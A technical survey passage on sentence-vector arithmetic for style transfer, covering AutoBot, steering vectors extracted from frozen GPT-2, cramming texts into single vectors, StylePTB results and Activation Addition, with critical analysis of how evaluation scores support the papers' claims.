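AutoBot, a sentence autoencoder from 2021, returned to representing the whole sentence as a single vector. Its pretrained encoder stays frozen, and training adjusts only a bottleneck, which condenses the encoder's output into that vector, and a single-layer decoder, which reconstructs the sentence from it. The training task is denoising, adapted from the fill-in-the-blank exercise used to pretrain encoders like BERT.

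AutoBot changes sentiment with the basic offset recipe. On Yelp, its curve of accuracy against self-BLEU was similar to the DAAE's, even though only the DAAE had been trained on Yelp sentences. General pretraining could therefore replace training on the reviews. AutoBot's performance is stronger evidence for vector arithmetic than TextSETTR's higher scores, because AutoBot's decoder has no separate copy of the sentence to use. Matching the DAAE is still a modest result, because the DAAE kept little of the original wording once it changed the sentiment reliably.

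Freezing the encoder did not remove the need for training. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) point out in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* that autoencoders of this kind need either training on text from the target domain or pretraining on millions of tokens. AutoBot needed this training to learn a sentence vector and a new decoder that turns the vector back into text. Optimus and TextSETTR also adjusted the weights of the pretrained networks.

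## One vector that makes frozen GPT-2 write a given sentence (2022–2025)

In 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters asked whether vector arithmetic on sentences could work with an ordinary language model, without further training. For each sentence, they kept GPT-2's weights fixed and searched for a vector that, when added to the model's hidden states, makes it write exactly that sentence. They called this a steering vector.

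For almost every sentence they tried, researchers found a vector that makes frozen GPT-2 write it. It's less clear that these vectors are arranged so that arithmetic on them is meaningful, and later experiments on larger models give some reason to doubt it.

### Recurrent networks in 2019

In a precursor to this idea, *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether a language model could serve as a general-purpose decoder, so that a new task would need only a new encoder. They left building the encoder for later and searched for the vectors directly.

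They trained recurrent language models of three sizes on 50 million news sentences and froze the weights. These models pass their hidden states from one word to the next. They added the same vector z to the hidden states at every step, because information added only at the start might fade as the sentence went on. In the largest model, the hidden states hold 4,096 numbers in total. When z had fewer, they used a fixed random matrix to expand it to that length.

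With 4,096 numbers in z, the largest model reproduced 100 unseen news sentences with a BLEU of 99.8. The score fell to 77.0 with 2,048 numbers and 54.8 with 512. The two smaller models reached at most 92.4 and 81.1. Long sentences were harder, and after one wrong word the models rarely produced another right one. The larger models did about as well on transcripts of TED talks, although they were trained only on news. But when the target was a random string of word pieces, the largest model recovered much less of it beyond 25 pieces, so the method depended partly on what the model had learned about English.

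The search worked with conjugate gradient, an older optimisation method, but Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, never got above 1 BLEU. Subramani, Bowman and Cho concluded that a simple encoder probably wouldn't find these vectors. However, they tried Adam with only one step size, 0.0001, which may have been too small, since the later GPT-2 experiments succeeded with Adam at step sizes from 0.01 to 1. The 2019 paper suggests interpolating between sentences but doesn't test it.

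### The extraction algorithm

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and keeps a hidden state of 768 numbers for every position in the text. In each layer, self-attention updates these states with information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then updates each state separately. After the last layer, the output head turns each state into a score for every possible next word.

To extract a vector for a sentence x with T tokens, Subramani and colleagues proceed as follows.

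1. They start with a random vector z.
2. They run GPT-2 on the sentence and add z to the hidden states at a chosen layer, either at every position or only at the first. GPT-2 sees the correct previous words and assigns a probability to each next one.
3. They compute how a small change in each number of z would affect the probability of the sentence, and adjust z to raise it. GPT-2's weights stay as they are.
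4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 500 times.

The search is for

ẑ = argmax over z of Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z),

where the sum runs over the T tokens. To turn ẑ back into text, they give GPT-2 only ẑ and a marker for the beginning of a sentence. GPT-2 then writes by greedy decoding, which means that it always takes the most probable next token. It no longer sees the correct previous words, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

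To make GPT-2 write "the soup was cold", the vector mainly has to raise the probability of "soup" and "cold" in the right places, because GPT-2 already assigns a fairly high probability to "was" after "the soup".

### Where the vector goes in

The test set had 64 sentences each from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia, ranging from 5 to 128 words long. The table gives the BLEU score between GPT-2's output and the target sentence.

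| Where z is added | At every position | At the first position only |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings (the input to the first layer) | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward network | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Just before the output head | 6.7 | – |

Adding z at the output head fails because the head computes each word's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Adding the same z everywhere therefore changes a given word's score by the same amount at every position. That can make "soup" and "cold" more likely in general, but it can't put "soup" second and "cold" fourth. No later layers remain that could make the effect of z depend on the position.

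Subramani and colleagues suspect that the embedding layer captures only low-level information. z gave a BLEU of 33 just before the first layer's feed-forward network and 98 just after it. Every later location scored at least 95 until the last layer.

They also tried vectors with fewer numbers, using a fixed random matrix to expand them to 768. BLEU was 43.4 with 192 numbers, 83.3 with 384 and 93.9 with 576, and reached 100 only with all 768.

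A vector of 768 numbers takes up 1,536 bytes at 16 bits per number. By the paper's estimate, a 128-word sentence takes up 896 bytes as plain text. Even the longest test sentences would therefore fit into the vector letter by letter, so perfect recovery doesn't require the vector to summarise the sentence's meaning.

### Signs of order

The vectors seem to be organised to some extent. Subramani and colleagues ran the search from eight random starts for each of the 64 sentences from books. For 63 of them, all eight vectors recovered the sentence perfectly. They then plotted the vectors for 20 sentences in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. The plot showed 20 separate clusters, one per sentence.

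The t-SNE map shows that the vectors for one sentence are closer to each other than to those for other sentences, but not how close. The average of a sentence's eight vectors is better evidence. GPT-2 decoded these averages with a BLEU of 99.4, so the average nearly always made GPT-2 write the sentence too. Vector arithmetic needs some consistency of this kind, because if the search could end in eight unrelated places, the result of adding an offset vector might depend on the random start.

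Distances between the vectors of different sentences also reflect some of their meaning. The table shows the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between vector similarity and people's similarity ratings for the sentence pairs in the STS-B dataset.

| Sentence vector | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Averaged hidden states of GPT-2 | 25.9 |
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 42.5 |
| Averaged hidden states of BERT | 47.3 |
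| Extracted from GPT-2, layer 7 | 52.0–52.1 |
| AutoBot | 58.5 |
| InferSent | 68.0 |
| SBERT | 77.0 |

The last three had extra training on pairs of sentences labelled for their logical relation. The extracted vectors do twice as well as the averaged hidden states of the same GPT-2, which is striking because nobody trained them to reflect similarity. But their score of 52 isn't high. On a slightly different measure of correlation, they scored 51, while two more careful ways of averaging GloVe vectors reached about 72. The GloVe methods ignore word order, so comparing which words two sentences contain is enough to score well above the extracted vectors. The benchmark also doesn't test whether sentiment has a consistent direction. The vectors for "The soup was cold" and "the soup was delicious" could be close together whether or not it does.

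Interpolation between sentence vectors also looked smooth. Subramani and colleagues decoded points on the straight line between the vectors for "all was hot and good" and a complaint about a turkey sandwich that was "kinda blah". Seven tenths of the way along, GPT-2 wrote that the sandwich "was pretty darn good", which combines the subject of one sentence with the opinion of the other, as sentiment transfer requires.

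The other printed example is less convincing. It starts with praise for the food at a place called Four Peaks and ends with a remark about being young. In between, GPT-2 wrote "four years ago". Subramani and colleagues suggest that the space may encode something about time. A simpler explanation is that the vector still made "four" a likely first word, and GPT-2 continued with a common phrase. GPT-2 already writes fluently, so fluent text between two points is weaker evidence of an orderly space than it would be for an autoencoder trained from scratch. Two pairs of sentences are also a very small sample.

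Both examples also show that a vector can move some distance without changing the output. The first sentence stayed the same for the first three tenths of the path to the turkey sandwich sentence, so a small offset may have no effect.

### Signs of disorder

Random sampling gave much worse results. Subramani and colleagues took 4,000 vectors extracted from Yelp sentences, computed the mean and variance of each of the 768 components, and drew 24 new vectors from normal distributions with those means and variances. Only five produced full sentences, and the others gave single words or fragments, such as "wine", "kitchen" and "nomnomnom". None of the five sentences reads like a restaurant review, and one is the start of a news report about refugees from Iraq and Syria.

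The sampling procedure treats the 768 numbers as independent, which they probably aren't, so it would miss the region of real sentence vectors even if that region had no holes. The test does show that a vector can have ordinary values in every coordinate and still not correspond to a sentence. Xu and colleagues had found a similar problem with their autoencoder.

The researchers also tried to recover shuffled versions of the book sentences and gibberish made of tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the gibberish. The researchers take this as evidence that the vectors use GPT-2's knowledge of language and don't just store strings, which seems right. But the vectors recovered part of the gibberish too, so they can evidently force GPT-2 to write words that have no sensible connection. Some of the words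 in a perfectly recovered sentence may have been forced in the same way.

### 1,568 tokens in one input vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) stored much longer texts in a single vector. They placed a trainable vector in front of the text, like an extra first word, and optimised it in the same way with the model frozen. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. By this standard, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens of a book in Llama-3.1-8B, 512 in Llama-3.2-1B and 80 in Pythia-160M. The larger Llama did equally well on fan fiction published after its training, so it had not simply memorised the books.

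With random words, the limit for Llama-3.1-8B was 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues explain the difference by measuring information instead of length:

information gain = (bits needed to encode the text without the vector) − (bits needed with it).

The first quantity is low for text that the model can largely predict on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was nearly the same for books (about 4,870 bits) and random words (about 4,540 bits). A vector can thus supply a roughly fixed number of bits, and predictable text needs fewer bits per token, as in the soup example.

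Kuratov and colleagues' figure of 1,568 tokens comes from a test in which the model sees the correct previous tokens. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the experiment and let the model write by itself. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.1% with the correct previous tokens and 0.4% without them. The few errors in the first case were concentrated in the first two tokens, and when the model wrote by itself, the text after them went wrong. In another set of runs, accuracy was 99.96% with the correct previous tokens and averaged 40% without them.

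Tarasov and colleagues therefore add the tokens one at a time and continue only when all of them are right. This gave an average of 1,438 tokens, but in a further test greedy decoding still recovered only 68.5% of them. The search had stopped as soon as the right token was barely ahead, so tiny rounding differences during generation could change which token ranked first. When they required a clear lead and gave extra weight to tokens that lacked one, greedy decoding recovered every token, with roughly 600 to 840 tokens per vector. Subramani and colleagues always used greedy decoding, so their GPT-2 scores already met this stricter standard.

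### Scattered solutions for the same text

Kuratov and colleagues also examined how such vectors are arranged, using a smaller model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, and 64-token passages from government reports. They extracted several vectors per passage from different random starts, and all of them recovered the passage perfectly. The vectors for one passage were widely scattered: hardly any pair had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the similarities overlapped considerably with those between vectors for different passages. The model made errors in every case they examined when given vectors from the straight line between two vectors for the same passage.

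This is nearly the opposite of what happened with GPT-2, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Subramani and colleagues (2022) | Kuratov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Sheared-LLaMA, 1.3 billion parameters |
| Where the vector enters | hidden states of a middle layer | extra position before the text |
| Numbers in the vector | 768 | 2,048 |
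| Text | book sentences | 64-token passages from reports |
| Vectors for the same text | clustered; their average recovers the text | scattered; errors on the lines between them |

A vector's location affects how much it can hold. Subramani and colleagues also tried the input design on GPT-2 and got a BLEU of 81.7 with one vector and 98.5 with 50, which is still less than with a single vector in a middle layer. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, used one input vector with GPT-2 and recovered 11 of 20 snippets of about 23 tokens, but none of 20 passages ten times as long. With the same design on Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered every text they tried, so a larger model can make up for the less favourable location.

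The location may also explain the scatter. An input vector passes through every layer, so very different vectors may have the same effect by the middle of the network. A vector that enters in the middle has fewer layers ahead of it. Spare capacity may matter too. By the 99% standard, Sheared-LLaMA can hold 512 tokens in one vector, so a 64-token passage leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the vector, while GPT-2 needed all 768 numbers for perfect recovery. The search also used steps up to 100 times larger for GPT-2, and a search in small steps may end nearer to its random start. All three explanations are guesses, because none of these studies varied one of these factors while measuring the arrangement of the vectors.

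There is good evidence for this scatter in input vectors. Tarasov and colleagues ran several searches from the same starting point with different step sizes, in four models. The solutions were about equally good but typically 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from each other as from the starting point. The region around a solution in which the model still got more than 90% of the tokens right shrank about a hundredfold as the text grew towards the maximum length. Short sentences should therefore tolerate a shift in the vector better than long ones.

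*CoRoVA* (2025), a system for completing code, tried to train a network to produce vectors like those of Kuratov and colleagues directly from a text, without a separate search each time. Vectors for the same text could be far apart, and small changes to a vector often led to completely different output. The network could memorise a small set of examples but didn't learn a usable mapping.

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found more orderly solutions with a different design. They give the model two trained vectors, one of them repeated, and the model outputs the whole text in one pass. Solutions for the same text were almost always closer together than solutions for different texts. Points on the straight line between two solutions for the same text still failed to produce it, but gently curved paths at most 1.2 times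 as long worked. Mezentsev and Oseledets consider this promising for building an encoder. It is less helpful for arithmetic, because averages and offsets follow straight lines. Since solutions can cluster without their averages working, the successful averages in GPT-2 are more informative than the t-SNE map.

### Why exact recovery is not enough

Write D(z) for the text that the model produces from the vector z. Extraction ensures that

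D(z) = x

for one sentence x. Changing the sentiment by arithmetic requires that

D(z + λv) = x′,

where x′ is the same sentence with the opposite sentiment, and the same offset v has to work for thousands of sentences. The search only ever looks for a z that makes x probable. Nothing in it rewards a vector for giving a sensible result after a shift.

Perfect recovery of sentences doesn't show that the extracted vectors are organised in a way that makes arithmetic on them work. In a numbered list of sentences, each number recovers its sentence perfectly, but adding 100 to the number of a complaint about a soup doesn't produce praise for the same soup. Shen and colleagues (2020) make the same point about autoencoders in their first theorem. If the extracted vectors are better organised than such a list, it must be because the frozen model responds similarly to similar hidden states. That is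 plausible in the middle layers of GPT-2, and the averages and similarity scores support it.

There is direct evidence that an input vector can reproduce a text without capturing its meaning. Tarasov and colleagues changed the second part of a passage to lower case, which leaves its meaning intact, and the search for a vector moved in a markedly different direction. They also placed extracted vectors in front of questions from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the best continuation of a text. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%, even though the full text was still in its input. Blocking the vector's influence in the first few layers restored the accuracy but destroyed the reconstruction. The vector seems to produce the right words by disrupting the model's normal processing.

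Each text has many solutions, so choosing among them may also help. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) tried this with the two-vector design and Llama-3.2-1B in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*. They first extracted vectors for paraphrases of the same text. The repeated vectors of these paraphrases clustered together, but the other vectors did so only weakly.

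Bondarenko and colleagues then tried to give the weaker vector more meaning by pulling it towards the output of a trained sentence encoder. A weak pull left the two almost unrelated, and a strong one ruined the reconstruction. It worked better to require only that the similarities between the extracted vectors resemble those between the encoder's vectors. This brought their arrangement much closer to the encoder's and left reconstruction intact. They applied this requirement to only six texts at a time and did not try adding offsets, but their result suggests that an orderly arrangement and accurate recovery are compatible if the search optimizes for both.

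## Sentiment transfer with vectors extracted from GPT-2 (2022)

Subramani and colleagues used their extracted vectors to change the sentiment of Yelp sentences, following the offset method from the autoencoder papers. They report performance "comparable to models tailored to this task". The two scores they used support this claim, but a program that never rewrites anything could match them too.

### The experiment

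1. They take 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from the Yelp validation set and extract a vector for each. The vector enters GPT-2 after the seventh self-attention layer, and only at the first position, where the model reads the marker for the beginning of a sentence.
2. They average the vectors of each class and subtract one mean from the other to get the offset vector.
3. They extract a vector for each test sentence and add λ times the offset towards the opposite sentiment.
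4. GPT-2 receives the marker and the shifted vector, and writes a sentence by greedy decoding.

The vector is added only at the first position, so it can affect later words only through the self-attention layers above it, which use the state at that position.

Subramani and colleagues tried ten values of the strength λ, between 0.25 and 10. To measure transfer accuracy, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, to classify Yelp sentences. They used self-BLEU to measure how much content the rewrites preserved. They didn't measure perplexity or ask people to rate the rewrites.

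### What happens as λ grows

The paper prints the rewrites of ten sentences, five in each direction. Here are five of them.

| Input | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the desserts were very bland." | unchanged | "the desserts were very tasty." | "the desserts were very tasty." |
| "fries are n't worth coming back." | "fries are good." | "fries are good." | "fries are good." |
| "the taste is excellent!" | unchanged | "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" | "the taste is unpleasant." |
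| "it was delicious!" | unchanged | "it was a very bad night." | "it was a very bad night." |
| "i highly recommend this place!" | unchanged | unchanged | "i was very disappointed." |

Seven of the ten sentences were unchanged at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, three at λ = 1.5, and none at λ = 2.

The changes are sudden because decoding is greedy. A small shift has no visible effect until another word becomes more probable than the original. GPT-2 then continues from the new word, and the rest of the sentence can change completely. In "the desserts were very bland", the first word to change is the last one, so the rest of the sentence stays the same. The paper's other swaps that change only the opinion word, "excellent" to "unpleasant" and "gross" to "good", also come at the end of a sentence. In "i highly recommend this place!", the second word changes, and the new sentence no longer mentions the place.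 Ten selected sentences suggest, but can't establish, that the method preserves content best when the opinion comes last.

Larger shifts can also fail to produce the intended sentiment. At λ = 2.5, praise for fresh food and a good environment became "the food was produced in the past", which isn't a complaint.

Subramani and colleagues found that rewrites from negative to positive were more fluent and accurate than those in the other direction. Both directions use the same offset vector with opposite signs, so noise in the offset alone doesn't explain the difference. It may arise partly because deleting a word or two can be enough to remove a complaint. At λ = 0.5, one rewrite dropped a reviewer's phrase "bad idea", and another changed a wish to give "a zero star review" into a wish to give "a star". Both rewrites were less negative than the originals, but neither was real praise.

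### What "comparable" means here

The claim that the extracted vectors perform comparably to "models tailored to this task" rests on a plot of accuracy against self-BLEU. The vectors' curve, drawn across the values of λ, lies near the results of the cross-aligned autoencoder, AutoBot, the AAE and the DAAE. Of these four, only the cross-aligned autoencoder was trained on sentiment labels to rewrite sentences. The other three learned only to reconstruct text, so the plot supports the claim for just one tailored model, from 2017.

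That system kept little of its input. The table compares it and two of the autoencoders with the earlier trick of copying some sentences and replacing the others with a stock sentence. For example, a program that replaces 82% of the sentences has an accuracy of about 82% and a self-BLEU of about 18. Shen and colleagues published the systems' scores in 2020.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Self-BLEU | Self-BLEU of the copy-or-replace program at the same accuracy |
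|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, λ = 2 | 57.5 | 27.4 | 42.5 |
| DAAE, λ = 1 | 36.2 | 40.9 | 63.8 |
| DAAE, λ = 1.5 | 73.6 | 18.2 | 26.4 |
| DAAE, λ = 2 | 91.8 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 81.7 | 12.4 | 18.3 |

The program beats every system in the table without rewriting a single sentence, so a position near these systems on the plot is weak evidence of good rewriting. This matters particularly for the extracted vectors, because their printed examples at intermediate strengths mix exact copies with replaced sentences. The result doesn't make the systems worthless, since human rewrites also fall slightly below the program's line in the scores that Xu and colleagues published (70.1% and 25.3).

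The plot also doesn't show fluency, which is the main difference between the AAE and the DAAE at equal accuracy. A method whose curve lies near both could be as fluent as the DAAE or produce text as broken as the AAE's. Subramani and colleagues say that fluency is often a problem at higher strengths, where GPT-2 repeats words and phrases. The classifier could still count the output about the bitter taste as a success.

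They also say that methods using techniques from unsupervised machine translation perform significantly better, but that the results aren't directly comparable because those methods were trained on the Yelp training set and evaluated on a different test set. The cross-aligned autoencoder was also trained on the Yelp training set, yet they compare their method with it. The different test set is a better reason for caution, though it doesn't suggest that the gap would disappear.

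The method needs impressively little to get this far. Nobody trained GPT-2 to encode or rewrite sentences, yet "the desserts were very tasty" is exactly the right answer. According to Subramani and colleagues, the method stays competitive with the autoencoders even with ten exemplars per class. This is surprising, because fewer exemplars make the offset much noisier. By the averaging formula given earlier, the typical error at λ = 2 in a coordinate with a spread of σ is 0.28σ for 100 exemplars per class and 0.89σ for ten, which is almost as large as the normal spread between sentences. Either noise in directions unrelated to sentiment has little effect on GPT-2's output, or it does damage that accuracy and self-BLEU mostly don't measure.

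### Where the labels come in

Subramani and colleagues call their arithmetic "fully unsupervised". This is true of GPT-2's training and of the extraction, which use no sentiment labels. The transfer experiment does use labels, most obviously to sort the 200 exemplars into two classes, but very few compared with the 444,000 labelled training sentences available to the cross-aligned autoencoder.

The method also requires knowing a sentence's original sentiment, which determines whether to add or subtract the offset. In the experiment, the test labels supply this information. A user could judge a few sentences by eye, but a large collection would need a classifier. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, criticise the method for this reason. They add that n styles would require n × (n − 1) offset vectors, which is 30 for six emotions.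 This second objection is weaker, since all 30 can be computed by subtraction from six means, and it is harder to identify which of the six emotions a sentence already expresses.

Choosing λ also requires a way to judge whether the transfer succeeded. In the printed examples, the sentence about fries changes at λ = 0.5 and "my goodness it was so gross" only at λ = 2. No single λ suits both, since a small value leaves many sentences unchanged and a large one can damage those that have already changed. One could increase λ for each sentence until its sentiment changes, but detecting the change would probably require a classifier, which needs its own labels.

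Subramani and colleagues describe the cross-aligned autoencoder, by contrast, as "fully supervised", although many other authors would call it unsupervised too.

### Nineteen smaller changes

Subramani and colleagues also tested their method on *StylePTB* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a dataset with known correct answers. It contains 59,767 sentence pairs that illustrate 21 small changes, such as putting a verb in the past tense or replacing a noun with a synonym. Lyu and colleagues started from 7,719 short Penn Treebank sentences and produced most of the rewrites with rules, but paid people to write them for three of the changes.

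Subramani and colleagues used 19 of these tasks. They ignored the pairing, computed each offset from 100 random sentences per class, and set λ to 0.25. They scored the results with BLEU-1, a version of BLEU that counts only single words and so ignores word order, reported here on a scale from 0 to 1.

They report that the method is comparable to trained systems on tasks that require only "minimal edits". One example is adjective emphasis, which turns "the hot meat is on the table" into "the meat on the table is hot". The method scored 0.774 on this task, compared with 0.263 for a GPT-2 fine-tuned on sentence pairs. Across the 12 tasks with published baselines, it beat the fine-tuned GPT-2 on seven and Retrieve-Edit, which finds a similar training pair and edits its answer, on four.

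Adjective emphasis isn't a minimal edit, however. Lyu and colleagues ranked the tasks' difficulty by the average number of positions at which the original and the rewrite have different words. By this measure, adjective emphasis is hard, at 8.8 positions, and changing a sentence to the past tense is easy, at 2.4. Yet the extracted vectors scored only 0.478 on the past-tense task, while Retrieve-Edit scored 0.935.

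BLEU-1 helps explain this reversal. Adjective emphasis mostly moves words around, and BLEU-1 doesn't measure word order, so an unchanged input already scores well. The model may well have copied inputs here, since seven of the ten printed Yelp sentences were still unchanged at λ = 0.5, twice the strength used in this test.

Subramani and colleagues don't list a score for copying the input, but we can estimate it from published examples. *StylePTB* and *Fine-grained Text Style Transfer with Diffusion-Based Language Models* (Lyu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) each print one example pair per task. For example, changing "It is also planning another night of original series" to the past tense replaces only "is" with "was". Eight of the nine words stay the same, so a copy scores 0.89. The "copying" column below gives the scores calculated this way from the two pairs. These are rough estimates from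 very few sentences, not a measured baseline. The last column shows the 2023 paper's diffusion model, which was trained on *StylePTB*'s sentence pairs and generates text by gradually removing noise from word vectors.

| Task | Copying (estimate) | Extracted vectors | Retrieve-Edit | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a phrase from front to back | 0.88–1.00 | 0.819 | 0.541 | 0.978 |
| Adjective emphasis | 0.71–0.90 | 0.774 | 0.387 | 0.775 |
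| Remove adjectives or adverbs | 0.73–0.80 | 0.721 | 0.897 | 0.949 |
| Future tense | 0.72–0.80 | 0.699 | 0.899 | 0.985 |
| Active to passive | 0.67–0.78 | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.918 |
| Verb emphasis | 0.33–0.60 | 0.548 | 0.416 | 0.693 |
| Past tense | 0.86–0.89 | 0.478 | 0.935 | 0.986 |
| Remove a prepositional phrase | 0.80 | 0.393 | 0.798 | 0.950 |
| Remove a subordinate statement | 0.33–0.70 | 0.120 | 0.706 | 0.884 |

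The extracted vectors never score above the copying range, and the same is true on the three remaining tasks with published baselines. Their high scores therefore don't show that the method made the requested changes. Copying could also explain why the method beat the fine-tuned GPT-2 on adjective emphasis. That task had only 696 pairs, and one of the fine-tuned model's outputs was little more than the word "applications" repeated. Returning the input unchanged would have scored much higher.

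The tasks that replace single words strengthen the case for copying. The extracted vectors scored 0.825 on replacing an adjective with its antonym, but one offset vector can't represent this change because the right direction depends on the word. "Original" has to become "unoriginal" in one sentence, while another may need the reverse, so averaging over many such pairs should largely cancel the differences out. The score is easy to explain if most outputs were close to their inputs, since copying the printed example scores 0.89.

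*StylePTB* also gives trained systems the adjective to emphasise, which matters when a sentence has several. A fixed offset is the same for every sentence, so it can't specify which adjective.

Many of the outputs must have lost words that they should have kept, because copying the input unchanged would have scored far more than 0.478 on the past tense and 0.120 on removing a subordinate statement. For the two tasks that remove whole phrases, the offset may mostly encode sentence length and make GPT-2 stop too early, but without the outputs this is a guess. The past-tense score may also be a mistake in the table, since it is identical to one baseline's score, and another baseline's past- and present-tense scores appear the other way round in the 2023 paper.

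Other work on this dataset shows how much copying helps. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (2021) tested an ordinary trained rewriter with and without a mechanism for copying words from the input. The mechanism raised BLEU-1 from 0.505 to 0.838 on changing active sentences to passive. The paper also reports that its grammar-based model often wrote ungrammatical sentences despite good scores. For Yelp, *Style Transformer* (2019) lists the result of copying the input alongside the systems' results. A similar copying baseline for the 19 tasks would have answered much of the question, as would a test of whether each output had the requested property.

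### The cost of a search for every sentence

This method needs no training, but extracting the vectors takes a lot of computation. Each sentence takes up to 500 optimisation steps, so the 200 exemplars take up to 100,000, and every sentence to be rewritten takes up to 500 more. By comparison, an autoencoder's encoder produces a vector in one pass.

Montero, Pappas and Smith (2021), in *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models*, trained AutoBot for 100,000 steps, the same as the maximum number of search steps for the 200 exemplars. Each of AutoBot's steps probably took more computation, because training usually processes many sentences at once. But AutoBot had to be trained only once, whereas the search has to start again for every new sentence. Extraction is therefore much more practical for a small experiment on what a frozen model can do than for rewriting thousands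 of reviews.

Extracting the vectors takes longer with a larger model. Konen and colleagues extracted vectors from Alpaca-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 in the original experiment. To save time, they used only three layers, sentences of at most 50 characters and at most 400 steps per vector. The Yelp run still took 150 hours on one A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. After they discarded vectors that reproduced their sentences too poorly, 470 per layer remained, so each usable vector took about six minutes of GPU time.

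They also tried a much faster way to get vectors, which was to record the activations that the model computes anyway when it processes a sentence. This took at most eight hours per dataset, even for the 542,000 Yelp sentences, and the recorded activations predicted sentiment better than the extracted vectors did. Later work on this approach, such as *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), uses recorded activations, which avoids the search but still requires labelled examples and a choice of λ.

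## Adding activation differences while the model writes (2023–2024)

In 2023, several groups began building offset vectors from recorded activations, the hidden states a model computes as it reads text, instead of searching for a separate vector for each sentence. They subtract the activations for one kind of text from those for another and add the difference to the model's hidden states while it writes.

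This avoids the compute-intensive search. The newer methods still add an offset, but they have no sentence vector to add it to, so they usually control the sentiment of new text rather than rewrite an existing sentence.

### Love minus Hate

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) compute the offset from only two prompts (texts for the model to continue or answer), such as "Love" and "Hate". They first tried this on GPT-2-XL, whose hidden states each have 1,600 numbers.

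1. They pad the shorter of the two prompts so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. They run the model on each prompt and record the hidden states that enter a chosen layer, h₊ for "Love" and h₋ for "Hate".
3. They subtract one from the other, which gives a difference vector for each token position.
4. They run the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, add c(h₊ − h₋) to the hidden states at the start of the prompt, and let the model continue.

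The strength c, called λ in the earlier formulas, is usually between 3 and 15. Turner and colleagues choose c and the layer by trying a range of values.

GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the offset, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers printed the most compelling of three completions.

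Computing the offset takes only two very short passes through the model. Turner and colleagues also say that their method needs no labelled data apart from the prompts. The prompts "Love" and "Hate" are, in effect, one labelled example per class.

With a single pair of prompts, nothing averages out unrelated differences, and the effect can be hard to predict. In another example, the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" were subtracted from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". Adding the result made the model start talking about weddings, although one might expect the topic to cancel out because both prompts mention it.

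### How the claim about sentiment changed

To measure control of sentiment, Turner and colleagues gave models film reviews from IMDb and counted how often the continuation had the opposite sentiment. In an October 2024 version of their paper, they describe the results as "competitive" in one place, and in another as state of the art for turning negative sentiment into positive. The table shows the results for negative to positive. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the prompt and the continuation.

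| Method and model | Positive continuations (%) | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, no steering | 44.5 | 9.4 | 0.42 |
| OPT, Activation Addition | 56.4 | 21.0 | 0.36 |
| OPT, PREADD | 62.4 | 67.1 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3, no steering | 41.7 | 6.1 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3, Activation Addition | 66.9 | 15.2 | 0.28 |

PREADD, an earlier method, compares the model's predictions with and without an extra instruction and amplifies the difference. Activation Addition beats PREADD only when used with the newer Llama 3. On OPT, Activation Addition changes the sentiment less often than PREADD but produces much more fluent text, so the table doesn't establish that it is the better method for changing sentiment.

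The latest version, written for a 2025 conference, withdraws the claim. Its abstract says that the method "does not achieve SOTA" (state of the art). This version adds a sentiment test that applies every method to Llama 3.1 8B. A co-author's website reproduces the text under the paper's older title, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023).

| Method | Positive to negative (%) | Negative to positive (%) | Perplexity |
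|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.7 | 20.0 | 17–18 |
| Prompting | 26.5 | 24.6 | 18 |
| FUDGE | 36.7 | 30.2 | 18–20 |
| Activation Addition | 39.5 | 34.9 | 29 |
| PREADD | 42.0 | 33.9 | 19 |
| Language Model Arithmetic with a classifier | 47.1 | 45.9 | 17–18 |

FUDGE uses a classifier to adjust the probabilities of possible next words, and Language Model Arithmetic combines the predictions of several models. Activation Addition does better than prompting but fails more than 60% of the time in both directions, and its output is the least fluent in the table. Turner and colleagues explain that stronger methods had appeared since their first tests, and that their method did not reliably beat the others on a second dataset of toxic text.

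Adding activation differences works better for changing the topic than for changing the sentiment. In GPT-2-XL, steering toward weddings at the best layer made more than 90% of the continuations mention them, compared with about 2% without steering. A model can mention a wedding in almost any text, but a positive continuation of a negative review has to contradict what the reviewer has just written.

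### Averaging over many pairs

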